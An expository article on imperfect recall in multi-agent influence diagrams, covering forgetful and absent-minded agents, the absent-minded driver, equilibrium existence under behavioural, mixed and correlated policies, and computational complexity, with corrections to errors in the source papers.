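# Imperfect recall in multi-agent influence diagrams

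## What is a multi-agent influence diagram, and how does it show that an agent forgets?

In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) extended a graphical model of games to agents that forget what they saw or did, and to agents that cannot remember whether they have acted at all. They define both kinds of forgetting on the graph and work out what can serve as a solution when a game has no equilibrium of the usual kind because agents forget.

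Game theorists usually draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree, called the extensive-form game. Each fork is a move by a player or by chance, each leaf lists the payoffs, and an "information set" groups forks that a player cannot tell apart. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, proposed the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) as another way to draw a game. It builds on the Bayesian network, a graph in which every node is a random variable and arrows run into it from the variables on which its probabilities directly depend. The arrows never form a loop. A MAID adds decisions and payoffs for any number of agents.

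### Variables, policies and equilibrium

Fox and colleagues introduce the model with an example that has two agents, an autonomous taxi and a customer, Alice. Whether the taxi's journey count exceeds a quota ($Q$) is random. The taxi observes this and decides whether to offer a discount ($T$). Alice sees the price and accepts or declines the journey ($A$). The taxi aims to make a profit, but it pays a penalty if it is short of its quota and Alice declines. The municipality uses this penalty to limit the number of unnecessary taxis. Alice's payoff depends only on the price and her own choice.

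In the diagram, $Q$ is a chance variable (a circle), $T$ and $A$ are decision variables (squares), and the two payoffs, $U^T$ and $U^A$, are utility variables (diamonds). An arrow into a circle or a diamond means probabilistic dependence, as in any Bayesian network. An arrow into a square means that the agent sees the value of the variable the arrow comes from before it decides. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, and the values of a decision's parents are its decision context.

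The diagram has arrows from $Q$ to $T$ and from $T$ to $A$, but the absence of an arrow from $Q$ to $A$ shows that Alice does not know about the quota. To show the same thing in a tree, the modeller would have to draw Alice's choice at four forks (quota met or not, discount or not) and then group them into two pairs. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) note in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that a MAID need never be larger than the corresponding tree and is often smaller, though they grant that trees sometimes suit asymmetric decision problems better.

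The modeller supplies the payoff functions and the probabilities of the chance variables, and the agents choose the decision rules. A decision rule $\pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$ gives the probability of each action $d$ in each decision context $\mathrm{pa}_D$. A behavioural policy is one decision rule for each of an agent's decisions, with an independent random draw at each decision. It is a pure policy if every probability in it is 0 or 1. The taxi has four pure policies (always offer the discount, never offer it, offer it only above the quota, offer it only below). Alice also has four, since she too observes one of two values and chooses between two actions.

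A policy for every agent is a policy profile, $\pi$. Once the agents have settled on one, no variable lacks probabilities any longer and the MAID is simply a Bayesian network. The probability of any complete course of events is then a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents. For the taxi game this is

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(q,t,a,u^T,u^A)=\Pr(q)\,\pi_T(t\mid q)\,\pi_A(a\mid t)\,\Pr(u^T\mid q,t,a)\,\Pr(u^A\mid t,a).$$

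An agent's expected utility is the probability-weighted sum of its payoffs under this distribution. If agent $i$ has several utility variables, their expectations add up:

$$EU^i(\pi)=\sum_{U\in \mathbf{U}^i}\ \sum_{u}\Pr{}^{\pi}(U=u)\cdot u.$$

A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected utility by switching to another policy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, $EU^i(\pi^{-i},\pi^i)\ge EU^i(\pi^{-i},\sigma^i)$ for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\sigma^i$, where $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$.

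### The mechanised graph

The arrows described so far show what an agent observes, but not everything it has to reason about. The taxi never observes Alice's decision rule, yet it can hardly choose a sensible discount without some idea of how she responds to one. Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if the agent making the second must consider the decision rule at the first to optimise its own.

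Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) add this relation to the diagram in *Reasoning about causality in games*. Their mechanised graph gives every variable one extra parent, which stands for the probability distribution that governs it. For a decision $D$, the extra parent is a decision-rule node, $\Pi_D$. For a chance or utility variable $V$, it is a parameter node, $\Theta_V$. Each decision-rule node also has arrows running into it from the other extra nodes that matter to it. These added arrows may form loops, although the original ones cannot.

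The s-reachability test determines which arrows to draw between the extra parents. To test whether the distribution of a variable $V$ matters to the rule for a decision $D$, one takes the graph with the extra parents but no arrows among them, and treats $D$ and everything the agent observes at $D$ as known. If there is an open path from $V$'s extra parent to any of the agent's payoffs downstream of $D$, one draws an arrow from $V$'s extra parent to $D$'s.

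Whether a path is open depends on what is known along it. Where arrows pass straight through a variable, or fan out from it, knowing that variable closes the path. Where two arrows meet head to head the opposite holds: the path is closed until one learns the value of the meeting point or of something further downstream. (Rain and a sprinkler are both possible causes of a wet pavement. Once one knows that the pavement is wet, ruling out the sprinkler makes rain more likely, so the two causes have become connected.)

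In the taxi game, the path $\Pi_A \to A \to U^T$ is open because the taxi doesn't know $A$ when it sets the price. The taxi's choice of rule therefore depends on Alice's rule, and the mechanised graph has an arrow from $\Pi_A$ to $\Pi_T$. The path $\Pi_T \to T \to U^A$ is closed because it runs through the price, which Alice sees, so she doesn't need to know the taxi's rule. If her payoff also depended on the quota $Q$, she would need to know that rule to infer the quota from the discount. The path $\Pi_T \to T \leftarrow Q \to U^A$ would then be open, because its arrows meet at $T$, which Alice observes.

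A computer can run the test in time proportional to the size of the graph. The test finds every real dependence, but it can also report one that the particular payoffs cancel out, because an arrow means only that the dependence would matter for some choice of numbers.

### Perfect recall and its weaker relatives

An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it knows all its earlier observations and actions. In a MAID this is a condition on arrows. There must be an ordering $D_1 \prec \dots \prec D_m$ of the agent's decisions such that, whenever $D_j$ comes before $D_k$,

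$$\mathrm{Pa}_{D_j}\cup\{D_j\}\subseteq \mathrm{Pa}_{D_k}.$$

The earlier decision and everything the agent saw when making it are parents of the later decision. If the decisions of all agents can be put in a single order with this property, the game has perfect information.

Perfect recall is a demanding requirement, and some AI systems lack it by design. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) discusses the case of systems that must delete private data. Sufficient recall is a weaker condition, defined on the mechanised graph. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own decision-rule nodes form no loop. A game has sufficient information if the arrows among all agents' decision-rule nodes form no loop.

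*Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox's Oxford thesis (2024), proves that perfect recall implies sufficient recall. With perfect recall, any path that leaves an earlier decision's rule immediately reaches the earlier decision and its parents, all of which the agent still knows at the later decision. That closes the path, so later rules can matter to earlier ones but never the reverse, and no loop can arise. The converse is false. In Fox's counterexample, an agent sees the result of a coin flip, makes one choice, and then makes a second choice remembering the first but not the coin. Its recall is imperfect but still sufficient, because the coin does not directly affect its payoff. How it reacted to the coin therefore no longer matters to the second choice, and there is no loop.

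The taxi game does not have perfect information, because the taxi sees $Q$ and Alice does not. It still passes the weaker test for information, because the only arrow between the two decision-rule nodes runs from $\Pi_A$ to $\Pi_T$, so there is no loop. One can therefore work out Alice's best reply to each price first, and then the taxi's best pricing.

Hiding a variable is not always so harmless. In the job-market game that Hammond and Fox use in their joint papers, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm sees the degree but not the temperament. What a degree tells the firm depends on which workers choose to get one, and whether a degree is worth getting depends on how the firm treats it. Each rule matters to the other, which is a loop. (Fox's thesis at one point credits this game with sufficient information. The remark fits the taxi game,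 which the 2023 paper used in the same passage, and looks like a leftover from it.)

### Two ways to forget

Any agent without perfect recall has imperfect recall, which covers two conditions. Fox and colleagues call an agent forgetful if it knows which decision it faces but cannot remember the outcome of an earlier one, and absent-minded if it cannot tell which decision it faces. A night watchman with two doors to lock is forgetful if he stands at the west door and cannot remember whether he locked the east one. He is absent-minded if the doors look alike and he cannot tell whether he is at his first or his second.

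The ordinary graph can be the same for both watchmen. It has two decision nodes and lacks the arrow that would show that the watchman remembers the first decision when he makes the second. The two men differ in how many decision rules they have. The forgetful watchman can use one rule at the east door and another at the west, but the absent-minded watchman must use the same rule at both because he doesn't know which door he is at.

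The mechanised graph shows this through the convention that each arrow from a decision-rule node to a decision stands for an independent draw from that rule. An agent is forgetful if it has lost information between two decisions that have distinct rules. It is absent-minded if one decision-rule node has arrows to more than one decision. Two decisions can share a rule only if they offer the same actions and the agent could observe the same things at each. Perfect recall prevents this because the later decision always has more parents than the earlier one, so its rule must condition on more variables.

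Work on game trees makes much the same distinction. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) treats absent-mindedness as a special kind of imperfect recall, in which a single course of play passes through the same information set more than once. The "degree" of absent-mindedness is the largest number of times a course of play can pass through the same set. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, likewise treat absent-mindedness as a further problem that a forgetful player may have. *Conditional Recall* (2025) makes a finer division, splitting perfect recall into three conditions, none of which implies another: a player remembers its own past actions, it remembers whatever it once knew, and it can always tell what has already happened from what is still to come. Forgetfulness in a MAID covers failures of the first two, and absent-mindedness is a failure of the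 third.

Shared rules can also make the loop test give the wrong result. The definition of sufficient recall is older than the treatment of absent-mindedness in influence diagrams, and Fox and colleagues warn in a footnote that it assumes each extra node feeds only one variable. An agent that uses one rule for all its decisions has just one decision-rule node. Arrows into such a node always come from other nodes, so a lone node cannot form a loop, and the agent would pass the test even if it did not know whether it had already moved. The test therefore requires first checking that no decision-rule node feeds two decisions.

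### The absent-minded driver

The standard example of absent-mindedness comes from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997). A driver is on a highway with two exits. Her payoff is 0 if she takes the first exit, 4 if she takes the second, and 1 if she takes neither. The exits look the same to her, and when she reaches one she cannot remember whether she has already passed the other.

She would like to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, but she cannot plan to do so because she cannot tell the junctions apart. Her two pure policies are always exiting, which takes her off at the first junction and gives a payoff of 0, and always continuing, which gives a payoff of 1. If she tosses a coin before setting out to choose between them (a mixed policy), her expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1.

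Suppose instead that she randomises afresh at each junction and exits with probability $p$. She takes the first exit with probability $p$, the second with probability $(1-p)p$, and neither with probability $(1-p)^2$. Her expected utility is

$$0\cdot p+4(1-p)p+(1-p)^2=(1-p)(1+3p)=1+2p-3p^2.$$

The slope of this curve, $2-6p$, is zero at $p=\tfrac13$, where her expected utility is $\tfrac23\cdot 2=\tfrac43$. Any $p$ strictly between 0 and $\tfrac23$ beats the better pure policy. Randomising helps because it lets the same rule produce two different actions in the right order, which a pure policy cannot do. At $p=\tfrac13$, this happens with probability $\tfrac29$.

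The driver has no reason to depart from the plan on reaching a junction if she controls only her present action and takes her behaviour at the other junction as given. Fox and colleagues follow this approach, which they credit to Robert Aumann. If she exits with probability $\tfrac13$, she always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability $\tfrac23$. When she is at a junction, she therefore assigns probability $\tfrac35$ to its being the first and $\tfrac25$ to its being the second. Exiting now has an expected utility of $\tfrac25\cdot 4=\tfrac85$. Continuing has the same expected utility, $\tfrac35\cdot 2+\tfrac25\cdot 1=\tfrac85$, where the 2 is her expected utility on reaching the second junction.

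Fox and colleagues prove the general result in their Proposition 2, which holds the policies of all other agents fixed. If an agent is not absent-minded, for every behavioural policy it has a pure policy that does at least as well. If an agent is absent-minded across two decisions that can affect its payoffs, there are payoffs and probabilities for which some behavioural policy does strictly better than every pure one.

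The first half holds because, without shared rules, expected utility is linear in the probabilities at any one decision. In a given decision context it has the form $\sum_d \pi_D(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)\,\lambda_d+\nu$, where the weights $\lambda_d$ and the remainder $\nu$ do not depend on those probabilities. Moving all the probability to the action with the largest weight therefore never lowers expected utility, and one can repeat this for each context and decision until the policy is pure. The driver uses the same $p$ at both junctions, so expected utility has a $p^2$ term and can peak at a value of $p$ between 0 and 1.

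For the second half, Fox and colleagues construct a game in which the agent observes the same thing at both decisions. It pays 1 if the agent takes one specified action at the first and a different specified action at the second, and 0 otherwise. No pure policy can earn the 1, but a shared rule that gives both actions some probability sometimes does. This shows that an absent-minded agent can gain from fresh randomisation in some games, but it doesn't show that the agent gains in all of them. If the driver's second exit paid $c$ instead of 4, her expected utility would be $(1-p)(1+(c-1)p)$, which rises from $p=0$ only when $c$ is greater than 2. If $c$ is 2 or less, she does best to drive straight on.

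## Does a Nash equilibrium still exist when an agent forgets?

The absent-minded driver, who plays alone, always has a best policy because her expected utility is a continuous function of her exit probability and so has a maximum between 0 and 1. With two agents, a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies may not exist. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives an example of a finite game without one. Fox and colleagues use two variants of matching pennies to show that forgetfulness and absent-mindedness can each prevent an equilibrium from existing.

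### Forgetful Bob

Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins if the choices match, Bob wins if they differ, and the loser pays the winner 1. Bob has to submit his move in advance ($B_1$) and confirm it on the day of the game ($B_2$). By then he has forgotten what he submitted, so the diagram has no arrow from $B_1$ to $B_2$. If his two moves disagree, he loses regardless of Alice's choice. Bob's payoffs are as follows, and Alice's are the negatives of these.

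| Bob's two moves | Alice plays heads | Alice plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | −1 | 1 |
| heads, tails | −1 | −1 |
| tails, heads | −1 | −1 |
| tails, tails | 1 | −1 |

Suppose an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists. Alice cannot always play heads, because Bob would then play tails twice and she would prefer tails. The same argument rules out always playing tails. So she must randomise, which is optimal for her only if heads and tails give her the same expected payoff.

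Let $p$ be the probability that Bob submits heads and $q$ the probability that he plays heads on the day. Alice's choice affects the result only when Bob's moves agree. She is therefore indifferent only if he is as likely to play heads twice as tails twice:

$$pq=(1-p)(1-q)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p+q=1.$$

Bob then wins with probability $p(1-p)$ whatever Alice does, and his expected utility is

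$$EU^B=2p(1-p)-1\le-\tfrac12.$$

Bob can do better than that by playing the same side twice. If Alice plays heads with probability $x$, tails twice earns him $2x-1$ and heads twice earns him $1-2x$, and one of these is at least 0. Bob would therefore abandon any policy that keeps Alice indifferent, and the game has no equilibrium in behavioural policies.

### Why averaging two good replies can give a bad one

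The usual existence proof uses the function that maps each policy profile to the set of profiles in which every agent plays a best reply to the other agents' policies in the original profile. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this function, meaning a profile that belongs to the set it is mapped to. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the space of profiles is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, the function has a closed graph, and each set of best replies is non-empty and convex. A set is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member.

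Bob's best replies fail this last condition. If Alice tosses a fair coin, his expected utility is minus the probability that his moves disagree. It is 0 at $(p,q)=(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and negative everywhere else. At the midpoint $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, it is $-\tfrac12$. His only best replies are therefore $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and he switches from one to the other as the bias of Alice's coin changes sides. Alice would be indifferent only if he played somewhere between these two points.

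The gap comes from the product $pq$ in his expected utility, which is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

A game with imperfect recall still has an equilibrium if each agent's expected utility is concave in its own policy (the curve never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points), because the average of two best replies is then also a best reply. The driver's curve, $1+2p-3p^2$, is concave. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) applies this condition to games with imperfect recall. It proves that checking the condition is NP-hard in general, but it also constructs a sequence of efficient tests, and almost every concave game passes at least one of them.

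### Absent-minded Bob

In the second game, both pennies start heads up, and Bob decides whether to keep heads or turn his coin over. If he turns it over, he has no more decisions. If he keeps heads, he later sees a heads-up coin, cannot tell whether he has already moved, and decides again by the same rule. If he keeps heads first and turns the coin over later, he loses 2 and Alice gains 2. All other outcomes have the same payoffs as in ordinary matching pennies.

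Let $p$ now be the probability that Bob keeps heads whenever he decides. He ends with heads with probability $p^2$, turns the coin at once with probability $1-p$, and incurs the penalty with probability $p(1-p)$. Alice is indifferent when

$$p^2=1-p,\qquad p=\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\approx0.618.$$

Bob then earns $-2p(1-p)\approx-0.47$, but one of his two pure policies would again earn at least 0, so this game has no behavioural equilibrium either.

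The proof in Fox and colleagues' appendix, which Fox repeats in his thesis, uses $p^2=(1-p)^2$ instead. That would be correct if Bob moved again after turning the coin, but in the thesis's game tree that is his last move. The accompanying explanation also uses a penalty of 10 where the game specifies 2, but correcting both errors does not change the conclusion.

The shape of Bob's payoff gives a more direct argument. Let $s$ be what he expects from always keeping heads, a number between −1 and 1 that depends on Alice. His expected utility is

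$$(s+2)p^2+(s-2)p-s.$$

The coefficient of $p^2$ is at least 1, so the curve is U-shaped and is highest at $p=0$ or $p=1$. Bob therefore never wants to randomise, but Alice will not settle on a policy unless he does.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, describe a game with the same structure. An absent-minded driver is fleeing from a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or on the highway, while a camera covers the second exit. If she continues with probability $p$ at each exit and he waits at the first exit with probability $q$, her expected utility is $p^2q+(1-p)(1-q)$. Her best reply is always pure, and with pure policies the game is matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

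### Randomising once, before play

Forgetful Bob loses because his two draws are independent. Under a mixed policy, he instead makes a single draw from his pure policies before play and follows the result. A behavioural mixture is more general because the agent draws a behavioural policy before play and may then randomise again at each decision. It reduces to a mixed policy if the later decision rules are deterministic, and to a behavioural policy if the first draw has only one possible outcome.

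Fox and colleagues add the early draw to the diagram as a new decision node, $C^B$, whose possible values are Bob's policies. It has arrows to $B_1$ and $B_2$ and its own decision-rule node, $\Pi_{C^B}$, which holds the probabilities of the draw. The single arrow from $\Pi_{C^B}$ to $C^B$ shows that one draw governs both moves. In a mixed policy, the rules at $B_1$ and $B_2$ are deterministic and carry out the policy drawn at $C^B$. A behavioural policy doesn't need the node, so the modeller leaves it out. The diagram therefore shows whether a policy is mixed or behavioural, which a game tree does not.

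With mixing allowed, forgetful Bob's game has an equilibrium. Bob tosses a fair coin before play to decide whether to play heads twice or tails twice, and Alice tosses a separate fair coin to choose her move. Each has an expected payoff of 0. Neither can gain by switching, because Alice does equally well with heads or tails, and Bob expects 0 against her fair coin if his moves agree and −1 if they don't. This is the only mixed equilibrium, because Bob never plays a pair of moves that disagree in equilibrium, and without those pairs the game is ordinary matching pennies.

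A Nash equilibrium in mixed policies still exists when an agent forgets, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the agent's pure policies. The average of two best replies is therefore also a best reply, and Kakutani's conditions hold. However, a mixed policy can need many more probabilities than a behavioural policy. An agent that makes one yes-or-no decision after observing three binary variables has 8 decision contexts, so a behavioural policy needs 8 probabilities. A mixed policy needs 255, because the agent has $2^8=256$ pure policies.

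### When is an equilibrium guaranteed?

Fox and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that every MAID has a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies. Agents can do without mixing if the MAID has sufficient recall, which guarantees an equilibrium in behavioural policies, or sufficient information, which guarantees one in pure policies.

A MAID with finitely many variables and values has finitely many pure policies, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed policies. Under sufficient information, no loop connects the decision rules, so one can order the decisions and work backwards. Each step is a single choice by one agent, and its result depends only on rules already fixed, so at least one pure choice is optimal.

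Sufficient recall allows loops between different agents' decisions but not among one agent's own decisions. One can still work backwards, solving one group of interdependent decisions at a time. Each agent has at most one decision in a group, so its expected utility is linear in the rule it is choosing and the averaging problem does not arise. Hammond and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in this case, and Fox points out that the result was already implicit in Koller and Milch's algorithm for solving MAIDs.

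The second guarantee doesn't cover forgetful Bob because the best rule at each of his decisions depends on the rule at the other, which creates a loop. Absent-minded Bob's game has only one decision-rule node, so it has no such loop. Read literally, the proposition would imply that this game has a behavioural equilibrium, but it doesn't. The proposition therefore needs the added condition that no decision-rule node feeds into two decisions.

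Under perfect recall, every mixed policy has a behavioural policy that gives every outcome the same probability, so one can obtain a behavioural equilibrium by translating a mixed one. Fox shows that this simpler method is not available under sufficient recall. His example is again the agent that forgets the coin flip, with $A$ as its first choice and $B$ as its second. With probability ½ the agent draws a policy that plays $a$ on heads and $\neg a$ on tails, then $b$ after $a$ and $\neg b$ after $\neg a$. Otherwise it draws the policy that always plays $a$ and then $\neg b$.

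Under this mixed policy, after playing $a$, the agent plays $b$ half the time if the coin showed heads and never if it showed tails. No behavioural policy can do that, because the agent no longer knows how the coin landed when it chooses $B$. Losing this link to the coin does not affect the agent's own payoff, which depends on $A$ and $B$ but not directly on the coin. A behavioural policy can still give each pair of actions the same probability as before by playing $a$ with probability ¾ whatever the coin shows, then $b$ with probability ⅓ after $a$ and never after $\neg a$.

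### Does mixing give the agent its memory back?

A mixed policy works only if the agent acts on the same random draw at every decision. Bob therefore has to remember the coin toss that determined his submission, even though on the day he cannot remember the submission itself. *Imperfect-Recall Games* analyses a closely related game, a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter must choose the same side twice. It reports the mixed equilibrium but excludes mixed policies from the rest of the analysis because they would imply "a form of memory".

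The mechanised graph supports the objection. The arrow from the added node $C^B$ to $B_2$ means that Bob knows the result of the draw on the day. Since his rule at $B_1$ is deterministic, he can work out from the draw what he submitted, which the missing arrow was supposed to prevent.

Fox and colleagues partly accept this. They say it is often more natural to model a single agent as randomising when it reaches a decision, but that teams are different. Suppose two teammates take Bob's place. One submits the move, the other confirms it, and they cannot communicate during the game. They can toss a coin together beforehand and each remember the result. Neither has forgotten anything, and they could actually play the mixed equilibrium. If Bob plays alone, has lost the information and has no note to consult, the game still has no Nash equilibrium.

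Lambert and colleagues keep behavioural policies but change the equilibrium concept. Their multiselves equilibrium extends Aumann's approach to the absent-minded driver to cover games with several agents. In this equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its present action alone. Every finite game has such an equilibrium, but it can be a poor one. In forgetful Bob's game, one occurs when Alice tosses a fair coin and Bob tosses a fresh fair coin at each decision. Bob cannot gain by changing either move alone, so his payoff stays at $-\tfrac12$, although changing both moves to heads would raise it to 0.

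### What the guarantee is worth to the driver

The third guarantee has a further limit, because an equilibrium in mixed policies ensures only that no agent gains by switching to another mixed policy. The driver's mixed equilibrium, for example, is to drive straight on, which earns her 1. If she can also randomise afresh at each junction, she will switch to exiting with probability ⅓ at each one, which earns $\tfrac43$.

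The restriction makes no difference for an agent that isn't absent-minded, because some pure policy always does at least as well as any behavioural one. For an absent-minded agent, its effect depends on the payoffs. Absent-minded Bob has a mixed equilibrium in which he chooses with equal probability, before play, whether to keep heads throughout or turn the coin at once. Against Alice's fair coin, randomising afresh at each decision would earn him $-2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0, so he has no reason to deviate. The driver does have a reason to deviate, and it is hard to see why she could toss a coin before setting out but not at a junction.

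Behavioural mixtures allow both kinds of randomisation, which removes the arbitrary restriction. The driver's equilibrium is then the policy that earns $\tfrac43$. An equilibrium always exists in this wider class, as Lambert and colleagues note in discussing other work that uses it. But the memory objection still applies whenever the draw before play has more than one possible outcome.

### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

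A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that the agent would not want to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the agents never reach. A subgame is a part of the game that can be solved separately. In a MAID, the mechanised graph shows which parts are subgames, since a subgame must contain every variable whose distribution matters to a decision inside it.

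Hammond and colleagues prove that a MAID with sufficient recall always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies. Fox's thesis shows that a game can have none if just one agent has insufficient recall, even if the agents may use mixed policies.

The core of his counterexample is an adaptation of Wichardt's game that works like forgetful Bob's. A forgetful agent makes two moves, $A$ and $B$, and loses 2 if they differ. The only equilibrium of this core is mixed, and in it $A$ and $B$ are always equal. Fox then adds two agents and a signal:

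- Agent 3 chooses 0 or 1 and earns the number it chooses.
- The signal $X$ equals $A$ if agent 3 chose 1, and the opposite of $A$ if agent 3 chose 0.
- Agent 4 sees $X$ but not agent 3's choice, and earns 1 if it guesses $B$ correctly.

Since $A$ and $B$ are equal, agent 4 should copy the signal if agent 3 chose 1 and reverse it if agent 3 chose 0. These two cases are separate subgames in the graph, and subgame perfection requires agent 4's policy to be optimal in both. Agent 4 cannot tell the cases apart, so no policy meets the requirement.

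The graph separates the two cases because it assumes that the forgetful agent draws $A$ and $B$ independently. A signal about $A$ would then carry no information about $B$, and agent 3's choice would not matter to agent 4. Mixing correlates the two moves. Fox explains the failure by adding the correlation node $C$, which opens the path

$$\Pi_{D_3}\to D_3\to X\leftarrow A\leftarrow C\to B\to U^4,$$

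where $D_3$ is agent 3's decision and $U^4$ is agent 4's payoff. The result therefore depends on keeping the subgames of the original graph after allowing a kind of randomisation that the graph does not represent. If one draws $C$ first and looks for subgames afterwards, agent 3's rule matters to agent 4's and the two cases no longer separate. The profile in which the core plays its mixed equilibrium, agent 3 chooses 1 and agent 4 copies the signal is then subgame-perfect. Even on the original graph, it is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

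## What can a mediator add, and how hard are these games to solve?

A mixed policy lets a single agent coordinate its decisions through one random draw before play. In a correlated equilibrium, several agents rely on the same draw. A mediator draws a pure policy for every agent from a distribution $\kappa$ that everyone knows, and privately tells each agent its own policy. The agents are free to disobey. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying, given what its recommendation reveals about the others:

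$$\sum_{\pi^{-i}}\kappa(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\,EU^i(\pi^{-i},\pi^i)\ \ge\ \sum_{\pi^{-i}}\kappa(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\,EU^i(\pi^{-i},\sigma^i)$$

for every agent $i$, every recommended policy $\pi^i$ and every alternative pure policy $\sigma^i$.

Fox and colleagues draw the mediator as an extra node, $C$, that feeds into the agents' decisions. $C$ is a chance variable because no agent controls $\kappa$, whereas Forgetful Bob's node $C^B$ was a decision because Bob chose the odds of his own draw. Further nodes between $C$ and the decisions hide from each agent what the mediator tells the others. If everyone hears the whole draw, the mediator can only randomise among Nash equilibria, but private recommendations can produce payoffs that no average over Nash equilibria can match. A mixed Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents' policies are independent, so every MAID has at least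 one correlated equilibrium.

### Revealing one recommendation at a time

In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, each agent learns its whole policy before play. In a MAID correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws complete policies at the start but reveals each move only when the agent reaches that decision and has made its observations there. If an agent disobeys, the mediator stops advising it but continues to advise the others. Fox and colleagues adapted this from von Stengel and Forges (2008), who proposed it in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* for game trees with perfect recall.

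Giving advice in stages makes obedience easier to sustain. An agent considering disobedience knows only the advice it has received so far, so it has less information to exploit, and it would lose any later advice by disobeying. Some distributions that are not ordinary correlated equilibria are therefore equilibria when the mediator reveals the advice in stages.

Fox and colleagues show the difference in a version of the job-market game where signals are free. Alice is hard-working or lazy with equal probability. She knows which she is and sends Bob one of two signals, $a$ or $\bar a$. Bob sees the signal but not her temperament, then hires or rejects her.

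| Alice's temperament | Bob hires | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| hard-working | Alice 4, Bob 10 | Alice 0, Bob 6 |
| lazy | Alice 6, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 6 |

Bob gains from hiring only if he thinks Alice is hard-working with probability above $\tfrac35$. Without further information he puts it at $\tfrac12$.

Every ordinary correlated equilibrium pays Alice 0 and Bob 6. Fox derives this in his thesis from 24 inequalities, since each agent has four pure policies and three alternatives to each, but there is a shorter argument. Alice wants the job whatever her temperament, so she prefers the signal that is more likely to get it. If her recommended policy uses different signals for the two temperaments, the signals must be equally likely to succeed, or she would use the better one in both cases. If the policy uses one signal for both, the chances are equal anyway. Bob therefore hires hard-working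 and lazy applicants with the same probability, $h$, and expects

$$6+h\left(\tfrac12\cdot4-\tfrac12\cdot6\right)=6-h.$$

He can secure 6 by rejecting everyone, so $h=0$.

Fox and colleagues also state that Alice sends the same signal regardless of temperament in every such equilibrium, but their inequalities allow her signal to depend on her temperament. The mediator can toss a coin to choose between two opposite codes, one where $a$ means hard-working and one where it means lazy, as long as Bob cannot tell which code is in use.

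The staged version does better. The mediator tosses a fair coin to pick a signal $s$. If Alice is hard-working, the mediator tells her to send $s$. If she is lazy, it recommends a signal chosen by a separate coin toss, which matches $s$ half the time. The mediator advises Bob to hire if the signal he sees is $s$ and to reject otherwise.

| Case | Probability | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
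| hard-working, signal matches | 1/2 | 4 | 10 |
| lazy, signal matches | 1/4 | 6 | 0 |
| lazy, signal does not match | 1/4 | 0 | 6 |

A matching signal has probability $\tfrac34$, so Bob's belief that it comes from a hard worker is $\tfrac12\div\tfrac34=\tfrac23$. Hiring then pays him $\tfrac23\cdot10=\tfrac{20}{3}$, which beats 6. After a signal that does not match, he knows Alice is lazy and rejects her. Hard-working Alice obeys because the other signal would cost her the job. Lazy Alice has an even chance with either signal, so she has no reason to disobey. The expected payoffs are

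$$EU^A=\tfrac12\cdot4+\tfrac14\cdot6=3.5,\qquad EU^B=\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac14\cdot6=6.5.$$

The scheme works because lazy Alice never learns what the mediator would have told her if she were hard-working. If the mediator gave her the whole policy, she would know $s$ and send it. The mediator must also be able to verify her temperament. If it relied on her report, lazy Alice would claim to be hard-working and be certain to get the job, which would give her a utility of 6 instead of an expected 3.

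Neither player in this example forgets anything, since each makes only one decision. The gain comes from withholding information until Alice needs it. Advice given in stages can also remind an agent that does forget. In forgetful Bob's game, the mediator can toss a coin and recommend the same side to Bob at both of his decisions, so he no longer has to remember a random draw he made before play. The mediator can then use a separate coin toss to advise Alice.

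A mediator cannot help the absent-minded driver in the same way. It recommends only pure policies, so she can expect at most 1 by obeying. She could expect $\tfrac43$ by randomising afresh at each decision, but the definition of a correlated equilibrium leaves out this option because it compares obeying only with other pure policies.

### Computing a correlated equilibrium

Fox and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that one can find a MAID correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if the game has sufficient recall and its diagram has bounded treewidth. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

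Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To find it, one links any two variables that share a child, drops the arrowheads, and adds links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. These links are chosen to keep the largest group of variables that are all linked to each other as small as possible, and the treewidth is one less than the size of that group. A tree has treewidth 1. In the job-market game, Alice's temperament, her signal and Bob's decision form a group of three, and no group is larger, so the treewidth is 2. Calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network takes time exponential in the treewidth, so it is fast when the treewidth is small.

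The proof is a brief sketch based on an algorithm by Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel for game trees with perfect recall. Fox and colleagues observe that, under sufficient recall, the decision contexts correspond one-to-one to the information sets of a tree and can be put in the order the algorithm needs.

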